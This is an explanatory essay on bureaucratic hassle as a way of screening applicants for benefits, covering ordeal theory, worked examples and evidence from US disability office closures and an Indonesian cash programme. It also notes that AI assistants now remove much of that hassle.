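# AI assistants and the loss of bureaucratic hassle as a filter on applicants

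## What does it mean to use hassle as a filter?

Institutions that give out money, medical treatment, permits or hearings usually require people to fill in forms, find records, wait in queues, get through telephone menus and, if refused, appeal. This work stops some people from applying, and some economists argue that it tends to stop those with the least need. AI assistants, meaning systems built on large language models that draft, fill in or file paperwork for a user, now do much of this work with almost no effort from the user. This makes it a practical question what the work achieved and whom it harmed.

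In *Bureaucracy As Active Ingredient* (2018), Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist behind the blog Slate Star Codex, imagines an insurer that must by law pay for a new $10,000 drug for patients who would die without it. The insurer does not want to pay for people who are only a little ill. If it sent doctors a form asking whether the patient really needs the drug, they would nearly always tick "yes", because they have no reason to disappoint their patients. Alexander then supposes that a doctor needs an hour of painful phone calls just to reach the right person at the insurer. Doctors will make the calls for a dying patient, but those who only wanted to be obliging will suggest trying cheaper medicines first. The insurer then pays mostly for the sicker patients without having to refuse anybody, which matters because people can sue over a refusal.

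### The vocabulary

The hour on the phone is an ordeal, meaning a burden of time, effort or discomfort that an applicant must bear to get something and that benefits nobody directly. The lack of direct benefit distinguishes an ordeal from a fee. A $100 charge would leave the doctor poorer and the insurer richer by the same amount, but nobody gains the hour the doctor loses. Economists call such a loss a deadweight cost. Atzori (2025), in *Measuring Administrative Friction*, quotes the 1982 definition by the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser, "the imposition of deadweight costs to qualify for a transfer". Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that the benefit of steering help to the right people can outweigh the waste.

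The insurer is screening, which means separating applicants who should get something from those who should not when it cannot see the difference directly. In Alexander's story the screening works by self-selection, because the doctors decide for themselves whether a request is worth an hour. An insurer that sent its own physician to examine every patient would also be screening, at its own expense and without any ordeal.

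A programme can be judged by its take-up and its targeting. Take-up is the share of eligible people who receive a benefit or use a right, and targeting is how well the programme's help reaches the people it is meant for. If half of those eligible for a benefit never claim it, take-up is poor, but targeting may still be good if those people could manage without the money. The case for ordeals rests on that possibility. Take-up varies widely. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), the sociologist Pamela Herd and the public administration scholar Donald Moynihan put it at nearly 100 percent for US Social Security and about 65 percent for food stamps. *Reducing Administrative Burdens* (Moynihan and Hybschmann 2025) cites an estimate that Americans leave $140 billion in government benefits unclaimed each year, but that total doesn't show who is going without or how badly they needed the help.

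Herd and Moynihan look at the same forms and queues from the applicant's side, and use "administrative burden" to mean the learning, compliance and psychological costs of dealing with an institution. *Administrative Burdens and Inequality in Policy Implementation* (Herd, Hoynes and colleagues, 2023) gives everyday examples of each. Learning costs are the trouble of finding out that a benefit exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. About a fifth of the people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US payment to low earners, do not receive it. Nearly two-thirds of them file no tax return, often because they earn too little to have to.

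Compliance costs are the forms, documents, fees, travel and waiting. Tennessee once let families renew children's Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, only by post and on a forty-nine-page form. Almost 250,000 children lost their cover, most because their families returned the form late, incomplete or not at all. Psychological costs include stress, loss of control over one's own affairs, and stigma, such as the shame a shopper feels at the till when paying with food stamps. The way a programme is presented seems to affect stigma. Researchers have found little stigma attached to the tax credit, perhaps because it comes through the tax system and goes to people in work.

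Two looser terms, "red tape" and "sludge", often appear in the same discussions, and both imply criticism. Red tape, in the definition Atzori adopts, means rules that stay in force and take effort to obey but do nothing for their intended purpose. Sludge means excessive or unjustified friction that gets between people and what they want. The term applies to businesses as much as to government, and Behavioral Scientist's *Intentional and Unintentional Sludge* gives cancelling a subscription and obtaining a rebate as examples. Atzori contrasts an identity check in proportion to the risk of fraud, which is justified friction, with a requirement to submit on paper, in person, what could have been sent electronically, which is sludge.

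Neither "ordeal" nor "administrative burden" implies that friction is good or bad, but economists who write about ordeals generally suppose it is useful, and scholars of administrative burden generally suspect it does harm. *Burdens, Sludge, Ordeals, Red Tape, Oh My!* (Madsen, Mikkelsen and Moynihan, 2020) compares the four terms in its title on points such as who bears the friction and whether anyone designed it. An hour on hold could fairly be called any of the four, depending on what it accomplishes.

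### Three jobs that hassle can do

Besides sorting patients, Alexander's phone calls limit the number of requests, since a doctor has only so many hours in the week. They also make each request more credible, since a doctor who spent an hour on it is probably sincere. People who defend or attack paperwork often have only one of these functions in mind.

Economists are interested in hassle as a way to sort applicants by need. This works only if need is what makes people persevere, and Herd, Hoynes and colleagues doubt that it usually is. Education, money, good health, a flexible work schedule and a reliable internet connection also help people finish a form, and the neediest tend to have less of all of them. The researchers accept that whether a given burden improves or worsens targeting is an empirical question. They also point out that hassle can do damage even when it keeps out those with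 the least need. Tedious enrolment in health insurance discourages younger and healthier people most, and an insurance pool needs them to balance the older and sicker ones.

Hassle can also ration, which means holding volume down to what a budget or a staff can handle. Rationing is cruder than sorting because it works whoever drops out. In an Ohio programme for homeowners facing foreclosure, document requirements kept the caseload manageable but sorted people badly. Stephanie Pierce and Stephanie Moulton, whose study Herd, Hoynes and colleagues summarise, found that when the state relaxed those requirements, targeting improved, as help reached needy people who had struggled to prove their situation. The programme also became congested, because the state did not have the capacity to deal with the extra demand.

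The remaining use of hassle is to show that an applicant is serious or able. An application does this when it works as a costly signal, something harder to produce for people who lack the quality in question, such as a careful cover letter. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, describe something similar in court claims and objections to tax valuations, where the complexity of the procedure and the professional knowledge it required long governed who filed and how well. Lawmakers sometimes seem to want proof of seriousness for its own sake. Herd and Moynihan observe that US policymakers are more comfortable giving legal status to undocumented immigrants who have overcome a series of barriers. The bill the Senate passed in 2013 would have required them to wait ten years before applying, learn English, document continuous residence and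 work, and pay a $1,000 fine on top of the usual fees.

A single form may do all three jobs, and the office that issues it may never have asked which of them it relies on. The difference becomes clear when the hassle disappears. Suppose a machine starts making the doctor's phone calls. If the calls were sorting patients, the insurer starts to receive requests for people who are only slightly ill, and it may be slow to notice because each request looks the same as before. If the calls were holding volume down, the trouble is obvious within weeks, because a backlog builds up or the drug budget runs out, and dying patients wait along with everybody else.

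If the calls were a sign that the doctor meant the request, losing them might hardly change the number of requests, but the insurer would need another way to tell considered requests from routine ones. Hiring more staff would clear a backlog, but it would not make the calls a useful sign again, because anybody can now produce them. The calls may also have been a poor filter all along, keeping out patients whose doctors were overworked. Those patients are better off without the calls, even if the queue gets longer.

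### Designed, tolerated and accidental hassle

Alexander himself had doubts about whether every procedure that keeps people away has a purpose. The Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues driving licences in many US states, loses nothing by granting one and has no reason to find out who wants it most, yet Americans constantly complain about its bureaucracy. If its procedures can be that tedious for no reason, the same may be true of most other offices.

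Some hassle is deliberate, though written proof is rare. In June 1940 Breckinridge Long, an assistant secretary at the US State Department, wrote a memo telling colleagues how they could hold up immigration without announcing a ban. He suggested advising consuls to "put every obstacle in the way", to ask for additional evidence and to use administrative devices that would "postpone and postpone and postpone" the visas, according to the text on DocsTeach, the US National Archives' teaching site. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Breckinridge Long* adds that the department never used the memo to halt all immigration. The method was older than the memo, since Herd and Moynihan report that the department had told its consuls in Germany as early as 1930 to issue no more than a tenth of the visas that the quota allowed.

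Other hassle survives because it saves money, whatever its origin. Schmitz and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, write that some governments knowingly tolerate burdens that reduce take-up. They also report that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions explicitly bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. This is normal forecasting practice, so it isn't evidence that officials want people to stay away. But it does mean that the budget doesn't cover everyone entitled to claim, and that a department which made claiming much easier would have to find more money.

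Hassle can also build up without anyone wanting it. Jordan Kyle, a researcher who used to work in the White House budget office, traces how this happened to food stamps in *When policymakers add administrative burdens while expanding access*. Under the 1964 law, households qualified if their income was a substantial obstacle to an adequate diet. In the 1970s Congress opened the programme to people in rehabilitation centres and disaster areas, and let households deduct certain expenses from their income. Deductions help, for example, older people with high medical bills who might otherwise look too well off to qualify. Each provision let more people in but also added a question to the form and a document to prove the answer, so one question about income grew into a questionnaire of several pages.

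Kyle calls this "layering" and distinguishes it from neglect, since legislators and officials chose each addition deliberately, though nobody chose the total. Atzori explains why such totals seldom shrink. Administrators rarely go through their own procedures as applicants do. A needless step burdens a great many people slightly, and an official who removes one risks blame if something then goes wrong.

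The three kinds can look identical from outside, and Florida's unemployment system shows how hard it can be to tell them apart. The public radio station WGCU (2020) reported that by 20 April 2020, after mass layoffs in the pandemic, only 6 percent of Floridians who had applied for benefits had received a payment. That August the governor, Ron DeSantis, said he had studied how the system was built and thought its designers had wanted "pointless roadblocks" to make people give up. He was not sure that his predecessor Rick Scott, under whom the system opened in 2013, had intended this.

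Scott had already dismissed the same accusation as "obviously false" in a letter to the *Miami Herald* (2020), when it rested on one anonymous source in Politico. He pointed out that the legislature had ordered the system, and the state had picked the contractor, before he took office. The state did have a possible motive, because limiting benefits would keep down the unemployment taxes that Florida businesses pay. Fox News relayed a Politico estimate that put the saving at $2.3 billion between 2011 and 2020. DeSantis, however, had a strong motive to blame someone else, because the system failed while he was governor. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues still list Florida among the states that complicated the application process in order to spend less. They may well be right, but a bad website could also have saved the state money if officials had merely tolerated it or been incompetent, and no document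 like Long's memo has emerged from Florida.

An institution can come to depend on hassle that nobody planned. In the more serious cases of surging demand that Schmitz and colleagues collected, courts and tax authorities had few limits on how much people could send in, and the difficulty of submitting anything had protected them. An AI assistant can now explain the rules in plain language, check a person's circumstances against them, and write the application, complaint or appeal. An assistant with tools and some autonomy, usually called an agent, can also gather the supporting documents, navigate a website, track deadlines and follow up when there is no reply.

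## When does an ordeal pick out the right people?

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) set out the economic argument for ordeals in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*. They imagine a government that wants to help people in need but cannot observe what determines need, such as earning ability, health or undeclared income. If it could, it would pay each person the right amount. Instead it relies on indicators such as reported earnings and medical bills, which people can alter. Someone who could earn a good wage may work less to look poor. Nichols and Zeckhauser call such a person an impostor, although an impostor need not lie or break any law.

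### How a restriction can help the person it restricts

In their numerical example, a high earner makes 2 for each unit of effort and a low earner makes 1. Each has ten units of time to divide between work and leisure. Wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption plus the logarithm of leisure, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The government wants to tax the high earner and give the money to the low earner. It cannot see their wages, so it has to pay anyone whose income is below a limit and tax anyone whose income is above it. If the payment is too generous, the high earner will work less, fall below the limit and claim it too. This risk restricts how much the government can offer the low earner.

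If the limit is high enough for the low earner to work as much as they like, they earn 4.375, and the largest payment that does not tempt the high earner is 1.25. Lowering the limit to 3.6 lets the government raise the payment to 1.575. The low earner's total income falls from 5.625 to 5.175, but they work less, and their wellbeing rises from 3.454 to 3.500. The high earner now pays more tax, and their wellbeing falls by a smaller amount, from 3.783 to 3.748.

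This works because the limit hurts an impostor more than the low earner. The low earner was already earning the amount that suited them best, so a slightly lower limit makes little difference. A high earner pretending to be poor already earns far less than they would like, so every further cut is painful. The government can therefore make the payment more generous.

The same reasoning can justify giving goods instead of cash. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a government that pays $5,000 to people who report an income of $1,000, some of whom are hiding another $9,000. The honest claimants spend $2,000 a year on cheap housing, and those with hidden income spend $4,000 on better housing. If the government instead gives $3,000 in cash and $2,000 worth of the cheap housing, the honest claimants lose nothing, but the others get a home they would not have chosen.

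An ordeal is the extreme case of a restriction, one that consists entirely of waste. Suppose one person would gain 100 from a benefit and another would gain 10. A procedure that imposes a burden of 11 on each will deter the second person and leave the first with a net gain of 89. Since the burden is the same for both, the sorting comes entirely from the difference in what they would gain.

An ordeal selects people even better if it is less of a burden for those with greater need. Nichols and Zeckhauser's example is a rule that public insurance pays for treatment only in hospital. Most very sick patients would want to be there anyway, so the rule burdens them little, while it discourages people with minor complaints. But it can still serve an individual patient badly. Shortly before they wrote, President Reagan had waived such a rule for a little girl with viral encephalitis who preferred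 to be at home, where her care would also be cheaper.

Their general condition is that restrictions "must impose substantially greater costs on impostors than on intended recipients". They thought governments could usually devise such restrictions, but warned that examples with only two people probably overstate the gains, because in a whole population any restriction will let some impostors through and shut out some people in real need. They also left out the cost of running the procedure.

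### A worked example

A programme with 400 possible applicants shows how much that condition matters. One hundred are needy and value the benefit at 100 each, while the other 300 value it at 10 each. Serving each person costs 50 in the same units. The office cannot tell the two groups apart and serves everyone who applies.

| | Who applies | Value to recipients | Cost of serving them | Hassle they bear | Net result |
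|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hassle | All 400 | 13,000 | 20,000 | 0 | −7,000 |
| Hassle of 11 for everyone | The 100 needy | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,100 | +3,900 |
| Hassle of 11, but 120 for half of the needy | 50 of the needy | 5,000 | 2,500 | 550 | +1,950 |

Without hassle, the programme spends 50 on each of 300 people who gain only 10 from it. Forms that impose a burden of 11 on each applicant keep these people away, but the needy bear a total burden of 1,100. In the last row, the same forms impose a burden of 120 each on half of the needy, perhaps because they are ill or read the language poorly. Those 50 people stay away, which halves the net result.

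The office would have trouble noticing this, because everyone it serves is needy whether the forms work well or badly. An official who looked only at the recipients would think the targeting was perfect. The missing 50 would show up only in a survey of people who had never applied.

The size of the hassle matters too. A hassle of 9 would stop nobody. A hassle of 60 would sort people as well as a hassle of 11, but it would turn the gain into a loss of 1,000. The cost of the service matters even more. If serving a person cost only 5, the programme would do best with no hassle, because even the people who gain 10 would be worth serving.

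These totals give gains and losses to needy people the same weight as other people's and as public money. By that measure, even the badly designed forms are much better than no forms. But someone who gives the needy about 2.6 times as much weight would rather drop the forms and pay to serve everybody.

### Why theory cannot say who will drop out

Economists have often assumed that time-consuming ordeals deter the rich, whose hours are worth more money. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues tested this on a cash programme in Indonesia (*Self-Targeting*, 2013), after first modelling when it should hold. In the simplest version of their model, applicants lose wages in proportion to the distance they travel, and an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. Only the poor then apply, and moving the office further away limits applications to even poorer people.

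Fairly ordinary changes to the model can reverse that last result. Suppose a poor worker earns $4 a day and a rich one $40, and applying takes half a day. The rich worker loses $20 and the poor worker $2, but each gives up half of the day's income. If wellbeing follows the logarithm of income, the loss hurts them equally. Adding a $1 bus fare would then hurt the poor worker more, because it takes half of what the poor worker has left for the day but only a twentieth of what the rich worker has left.

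But the benefit is also worth more to the poor worker, which gives that worker more reason to apply. Who applies therefore depends on the size of the fare and the benefit. Alatas and colleagues assume that households have no savings and no way to borrow. Such a household may be unable to pay the fare, however much it would gain later.

Extra distance can also burden the poor more if they walk and richer applicants take the bus, because another kilometre adds a minute or two to a bus ride but much more to a walk. Luck matters too, since some people happen to have a free afternoon or a neighbour going the same way. When an office makes applying harder, it loses the people who were already close to giving up. If a larger share of poor applicants than rich ones were close to giving up, the remaining applicants will be richer on average, even though the trip is a greater burden for each rich applicant.

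The model also includes a strong reason to expect an ordeal to sort applicants well. When officials check applicants' assets, richer people can foresee that they will probably be rejected, so even a little hassle may deter them. Alatas and colleagues concluded that theory could not settle whether ordeals pick out the right people and that someone had to measure it.

In the models so far, everyone correctly judges what applying is worth. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, allow for mistakes. In their model, people may underestimate what they would receive. Applying may also be a greater burden for high earners, because their time is worth more in wages, or for low earners, if they have more difficulty with forms. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo cite the argument of the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir that poverty imposes a "bandwidth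 tax", which makes poor people less likely to do things that would benefit them a great deal. Illness, grief or confusion could have the same effect, often when a person most needs help.

Mistakes about the benefit also change how much a deterred person loses. In the standard theory, a person who only just decides against applying loses almost nothing, because the benefit was worth about as much to them as the trouble of applying. But in the worked example, a needy person who expects to gain 10 when the true gain is 100 will be put off by a hassle of 11 and miss a net gain of 89. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo show that when people make such mistakes, better targeting no longer guarantees higher welfare. A planner also has to know how badly each group misjudges the benefit and how each group's applications affect the public budget, for example when people work less in order to qualify.

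*Screening Out the Needy* (2026), a study of work requirements for food stamps, also argues that some people lose the benefit however much they want it, because they cannot meet the requirement or cannot document that they do. In the standard theory, even an ordeal that targets badly can be worthwhile if the budget saves more than the remaining recipients lose in hassle. But if the calculation counts people who couldn't comply as people who hardly wanted the benefit, it understates their loss and makes the rule look better than it is.

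### Queues set their own price

An office can set the length of its forms, but the length of a queue depends on how many other people are willing to wait. *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (Barzel, 1974) works out the consequences. When something scarce is free or cheap, people compete for it with their time, and the queue grows until the next person to arrive decides that the wait is not worth it. Waiting balances supply and demand much as a price would, except that nobody receives the time people spend in the queue.

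Suppose the programme in the worked example has 100 places and uses a queue instead of forms, and that an hour of waiting is equally burdensome for everyone. The wait grows until its burden is slightly more than 10, when the less needy give up. The needy get all the places, each with a net benefit of almost 90, so the queue produces roughly the right level of hassle without anyone choosing it.

With 50 places, however, the needy have to outwait each other, and the wait grows until its burden on each of them is nearly 100, almost the full value of the benefit. Once the programme has paid to serve 50 people, the net loss is about 2,500. According to Clemson University lecture notes (2005) on Barzel's article, queues are best suited to goods that some people really want and others hardly care about.

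Making it easier to compete may not leave people better off. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* applies Barzel's theory to settlers who raced to claim land in Oklahoma, using the timing and location of more than 73,000 claims. Settlers raced faster when the land was better and when racing was easier, so their extra effort used up at least part of what easier racing had saved them.

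Queues favour people who can spare the time, and those people may not be poor. A retired person with a good pension can wait longer than a cleaner with two jobs. *Allocation of goods through non-price mechanisms*, a statistical study of people waiting for scarce goods, found that waiting does not necessarily direct goods to the poor.

### Prices, lotteries and direct checks

A fee of 11 would keep out the same 300 people as a hassle of 11, but the programme would collect the 1,100 instead of wasting it, for a net result of +5,000. However, a fee also tests whether people have money. A poor person who would gain 100 may not be able to pay it, while a rich person who would gain 10 may pay without thinking. Ordeals in health care have an advantage here, according to *Symposium* (Eyal and Herlitz, 2020), the introduction to a set of articles on ordeals in the journal *Economics and Philosophy*.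 Losing a dollar hurts a poor patient more than a rich one, but losing a day may hurt both about equally.

When a program gives out money, an ordeal has to sort applicants very well to be justified. In *Equity-efficiency trade-off in quasi-linear environments*, Dworczak (2023) considers a government that can either share a fixed budget equally or reserve some of it for people who complete an ordeal. Suppose it offers $20 for completing one. Everyone who would pay less than $20 to avoid the ordeal accepts. If the amounts they would pay are spread evenly between $0 and $20, the hassle offsets $10 of the payment on average, leaving them $10 better off.

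Half of the money therefore goes to waste. A small ordeal of this kind is better than giving everyone an equal share only if a dollar does more than twice as much good for the people who find the ordeal easiest as it does for the average person. Dworczak's result assumes that the ordeal is almost no burden for some people. If it burdens everyone, a small payment for a small ordeal is never worth offering, though a larger payment might be. The case for an ordeal is weaker still when the government has good information about applicants, because it can act directly on the differences in need it can see.

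Dworczak also concludes that a queue can pick out the poor only if people cannot pay someone else to stand in it, and that a complicated form is a bad choice because educated people finish it faster. Dworczak remarks that pointless red tape, which wastes everyone's time and energy and rewards no skill, may come closer to the ideal.

Ordeals are harder to justify when a government can also redistribute through income tax, as most can. Yang (2026), in *Screening Frontiers*, derives two tests for an ordeal used alongside taxes. The ordeal must be a greater burden for people with higher earning ability, and it must make people respond more strongly to a small tax cut when they decide whether to work. The second test matters because this response measures how well the tax separates people of different abilities. If the ordeal fails either test, the government should rely on taxes alone.

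A lottery wastes nobody's time, but it does not pick out the needy. If the programme drew 100 names from all 400 people, about 25 of the winners would be needy and the net result would be −1,750, compared with +3,900 for the well-designed hassle. With only 50 places, the lottery's net result would be about −875, compared with −2,500 for the queue. The programme could also require the 11 units of paperwork and then draw 50 names from those who finish it. The needy would still find the paperwork worthwhile for an even chance of gaining 100, and the net result would be +1,400.

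Dworczak recounts earlier theoretical work in which requiring wasteful effort beats a random draw only when, roughly, a few people value the good far more than everyone else does. An institution may not know whether this condition holds. *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) examines a regulator who does not know how people's willingness to wait relates to how much waiting burdens them. To guard against the worst case, that regulator should abolish the queue and give everyone an equal chance.

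The programme could also check each applicant's need directly. Suppose an official can do this without error at a cost of 5 per applicant. If all 400 people apply, the checks cost 2,000 and the net result is +3,000, somewhat worse than with the hassle of 11. If the people who would fail the check do not apply, the programme needs only 100 checks and the result is +4,500. A small burden on applicants can help deter those people, as in the model of Alatas and colleagues. Real checks make mistakes, and they usually require applicants to produce documents, so an institution that adds a check may also be adding an ordeal.

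### Is it fair to make people suffer for what they need?

Even an ordeal that sorts perfectly burdens the people it lets through, and the contributors to the *Economics and Philosophy* symposium disagree about when an institution may impose that burden. In *Strategic sorting*, Zeckhauser (2020) returned to the subject and defended ordeals in health care. Insurance or the state pays for most treatment, so patients have little reason to refuse care that hardly helps them. Someone has to limit care, and the patients who benefit most are the most willing to wait. Zeckhauser accepts that many existing ordeals are accidental, and recommends the smallest burden that has the desired effect.

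Eyal and Herlitz describe a patient who can see a family doctor at once but has to wait for a specialist. If people who need the specialist more also want the appointment more, the wait may sort them better than an official who has to guess which of them are exaggerating. In the same symposium, the philosopher Daniel Hausman defends ordeals on grounds of equality. He thinks markets distribute health care badly and unfairly, and that ordeals can discourage overuse while making access depend less on wealth. He even thinks they can strengthen social solidarity.

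Julie Rose, a political theorist, replies that people also have a legitimate claim to free time, which is unequally distributed by class and sex. Requiring people to spend hours on a process therefore places a heavier burden on those with little free time. An institution can usually find out roughly how much money people have and compensate the poor for a fee, but it cannot easily measure their free time and may have no way to give it back. Rose concludes that institutions should hesitate before imposing demands on people's time, though she does not conclude that doing so is always wrong.

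An ordeal may also burden someone other than the applicant. If a clinic moves to the edge of town to discourage unnecessary visits, wives and daughters may end up driving elderly patients there. The philosopher Anca Gheaus points out that a single ordeal can widen the gap between well-educated men and women while narrowing the gap between income groups, so people with different ideas of justice will judge it differently. Gheaus would design ordeals to benefit whoever is worse off. Eyal and Herlitz write that when insurers make doctors ask permission before treating a patient, this demoralises the doctors and tempts them to do less than their best for the patient, which may be wrong in itself.

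Some burdens may be unacceptable even if they sort applicants well. Eyal and Herlitz think it is clearly wrong to inflict physical pain for this purpose, and they suggest that a long wait for a specialist may be cruel if the health system knowingly relies on patients' pain to shorten the queue. They also ask whether an institution needs to impose the burden at all. It could tell patients to expect a six-month wait, then immediately treat everyone who agreed, since agreeing reveals how much they value the treatment. They call this the Willy Wonka test, after a scene in *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. The test would stop working once patients knew about it, and a public body could hardly keep such a policy secret.

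Nichols and Zeckhauser's original example contains the best answer to the charge that ordeals exploit the needy. The low earner puts up with a restriction but ends up better off, because the restriction lets the government offer a larger payment. In the worked example, the needy bear 1,100 in hassle and the programme saves the 15,000 it would have spent on the other 300 people. If that money pays for better benefits or more places, the needy get something in return for their trouble. An insurer that keeps the savings as profit, or a ministry that returns them to the treasury, can argue that it has prevented waste, but it cannot use this answer to justify the ordeal to the people who went through it.

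## Who is actually deterred by hassle and waiting?

People who give up on claiming a benefit rarely leave a record, so researchers have to infer who they were. The most reliable studies compare similar places or people after a government makes a benefit harder or easier to claim, to see how the mix of applicants or recipients changes. Some found that hassle kept out people with strong claims, some that it kept out people with weak ones, and some that it hardly changed the mix.

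### When US disability offices closed

The US Social Security Administration runs two programmes for disabled people. Disability Insurance is for those who have worked long enough to qualify, and Supplemental Security Income is for those with very little income or savings. The agency's local offices help people fill in long forms about their treatment, work history and daily activities. Examiners in separate state offices then decide who counts as disabled.

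The agency closed 118 local offices after 2000. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) compared 1,110 postal areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Areas that kept their offices would have been a poorer comparison because the agency tended to close offices in places with fewer applications.

Applications fell by 10 percent and awards by 16 percent, and both were still down two years later. Because awards fell more than applications, the share of applicants who succeeded shrank by about 7 percent (0.84 divided by 0.90 is 0.93). This is the evidence that targeting got worse, since that share would have risen if mainly people with weak cases had given up. The average area lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 awards per quarter, so nearly four in five of the people who gave up would have received benefits, compared with about 55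 percent of applicants in the comparison areas.

This measure assumes that examiners are usually right about who deserves benefits, and that the closings changed who applied, not how well they applied. Someone who fills in the forms alone may forget to mention a medical condition and be denied, which would reduce awards even if the same people applied. Examiners do send incomplete applications back to the local office, but Deshpande and Li could not rule out this explanation.

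The researchers also grouped applicants by how their cases ended. Applications fell by 34 percent among people who lost at first but won on appeal, and by 17 percent among those who won initially with a condition that might improve. They fell by only 3 percent among people whose severe conditions examiners did not expect to improve, and by 5 percent among people who never won. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, the researchers' explanation is that people in very poor health and people with few skills both give up little by spending time on an application. The 34 percent figure may be somewhat too high, because people who applied but no longer had the help to appeal would move into the group that never won.

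After an office closed, applications fell most among people with the least schooling. They fell by 14 percent among those who had not finished high school, 7 percent among high school graduates and 5 percent among college graduates. They also fell by 11 percent among people who had earned less than $5,000 a year, compared with 4 percent among those who had earned over $25,000. Some people applied online or used a representative instead. Online applications rose by 14 percent, mostly because more high school graduates applied that way. The number of applicants with a representative rose by 26 percent, though few had one to begin with. Only Disability Insurance accepted online applications at the time, and adult applications to it fell by half as much as those to Supplemental Security Income.

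Whether the closings were a mistake depends on whom the programmes are for. Deshpande and Li estimate that, by the government's standard of severity, the costs to society were 5.4 times the benefits, a net loss of $1.2 billion. But if only people with the most severe conditions deserve support, the closings did more good than harm, because very few of those people gave up.

### Why congestion mattered more than travel

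After a closing, the drive to the nearest office took 10 minutes longer on average, and the journey by public transport took 37 minutes longer. That office also became busier. Staff from the closed office could usually move to another one nearby, but visitors still waited almost five minutes longer, an increase of about a third. Offices took 3.4 days longer to process an application, and the number of applications taking more than 40 days rose by 70 percent.

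Deshpande and Li could separate these effects because the next office could be far away but quick, or close by but already slow. They attribute 54 percent of the fall in applications to congestion and only 4 percent to driving distance. The other 42 percent came from other difficulties of changing offices, which might include finding out where to go or losing staff who had good contacts with local doctors. Most people deal with their office by phone, so they hardly notice the distance, but a busy office affects them as much as visitors.

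People in neighbouring areas kept their office and had no further to travel. They only had to share it with more people, yet their applications fell by 4.6 percent and their awards by 9.3 percent.

Five more minutes in a waiting room would not stop many people from claiming a disability pension. Deshpande and Li treat waiting and processing times as signs of a wider problem, which could include rushed or less competent help. They calculate that applicants behaved as if their time were worth $100 an hour, although the average applicant had earned only about $15,000 a year. These people may have lost help that extra time could not replace, or they may have underestimated what they would receive, as in Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's model.

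### Having to apply in Indonesia

The Indonesian experiment by Alatas and colleagues produced the best evidence in favour of ordeals. The government was extending a cash programme that pays very poor families with children or a pregnant member an average of $130 a year for six years. Officials cannot observe what a family lives on, so they estimate it from about 30 questions, such as what kind of roof the family has and whether it owns a motorbike.

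In 2011 the researchers randomly divided 400 villages into two groups. In 200 villages, officials followed their usual procedure. They listed possibly poor households using earlier surveys and village leaders' suggestions, visited them at home and enrolled those who passed the test. In the other 200, families had to travel up to a few kilometres to a registration site, queue and take the same test there. This cost the average household about $1.70 in time and money.

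Poor families were much more likely to make the trip. Alatas and colleagues found that 61 percent of households at the 5th percentile of consumption applied, compared with 39 percent in the middle and 10 percent near the top. Recipients in villages where people had to apply consumed 21 percent less per person than recipients in villages with the usual procedure, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to receive the money. The researchers estimate that, for the same budget, making people apply reduced poor families' total shortfall below the poverty line by 29 to 41 percent more than the usual procedure did, even after counting the trouble of applying.

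Part of this advantage arose because the officials' list had missed many poor families, who could now apply. The researchers therefore calculated who would have received the money if officials had tested every household in the village. The recipients in the villages with applications were still poorer on average. An asset test cannot detect families who live better than their few possessions suggest, but these families were less likely to apply.

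The sorting was far from perfect, since about a third of the surveyed households that would have passed the test never applied. The comparison of recipients also rests on small numbers. Only 73 of the 2,000 surveyed households in the villages with applications received the money, and 86 of the 1,998 in the other villages.

Alatas and colleagues also tested whether a more demanding ordeal would sort people better, by placing the registration site further away in half of the villages where families had to apply. Fewer people came, but rich and poor dropped out in roughly equal proportions, so the extra distance added to the burden without improving targeting.

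The likely reason, as in the researchers' model, is that better-off families expected to fail the asset test. A household in the middle of the range had only a 3.6 percent chance of passing, and richer households had even less. Organisers had also told people in each hamlet that the programme was for the very poor.

The break-even chance is the lowest chance of success at which applying is worth its cost, and it equals the cost divided by the value of success. In one calculation, Alatas and colleagues suppose that a household values each year's money half as much as the previous year's. Six years of payments are then worth about $128, so a trip that costs $1.70 has a break-even chance of 1.3 percent. Many better-off families have a lower chance of success than that and many poor ones have a far higher chance, so even a cheap trip separates them. On the same assumption, about 44 percent of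 the population should never apply.

A slightly longer trip raises the break-even chance by a fraction of a percentage point, so it matters little to families who had already decided to stay at home. It mostly deters people for whom that day was inconvenient anyway, and they may be rich or poor. According to *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting*, an earlier version of the study, waiting times would have had to triple, to nine hours or more, to improve the sorting detectably.

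### Why the two countries differ

The American and Indonesian results are easier to reconcile than they look. Deshpande and Li (2017) pointed out in an earlier draft of *Who Is Screened Out?* that Indonesia went from no hassle to a little, while the American office closings made an already difficult application harder. The closer comparison is therefore with the Indonesian villages whose registration sites were farther away, where the extra hassle also failed to improve targeting. The kind of hassle differed too. Almost anyone can walk a few kilometres and queue, but applying for disability benefits requires people to understand the forms and collect medical records, and closing an office removes the staff who help them do this.

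Applicants' ability to predict the result may matter just as much. A family with a motorbike and a solid roof could tell that the Indonesian programme was not meant for them, but a person with depression or a bad back has much less idea what an American examiner will decide. The closings most discouraged disability applicants whose cases were good but not obvious.

### Welfare and food stamp offices

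Governments have also closed offices that handle other benefits, with less clear effects on targeting. British Columbia cut its social assistance offices from 128 to 64 between 1999 and 2014. These offices handled both welfare for very poor households and a separate payment for people with severe disabilities. *The Effects of Field Office Closures on Social Assistance Take-up and Targeting* (Hicks, 2025) compares areas that lost an office with similar areas that did not.

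Closings reduced the number of people on welfare by 11.5 percent. The number on disability assistance fell by 1.6 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. The people who went without welfare would each have received about 7,200 Canadian dollars a year. Applying for welfare could involve up to thirty forms, an interview and, from 2002, a three-week wait during which most applicants had to look for work.

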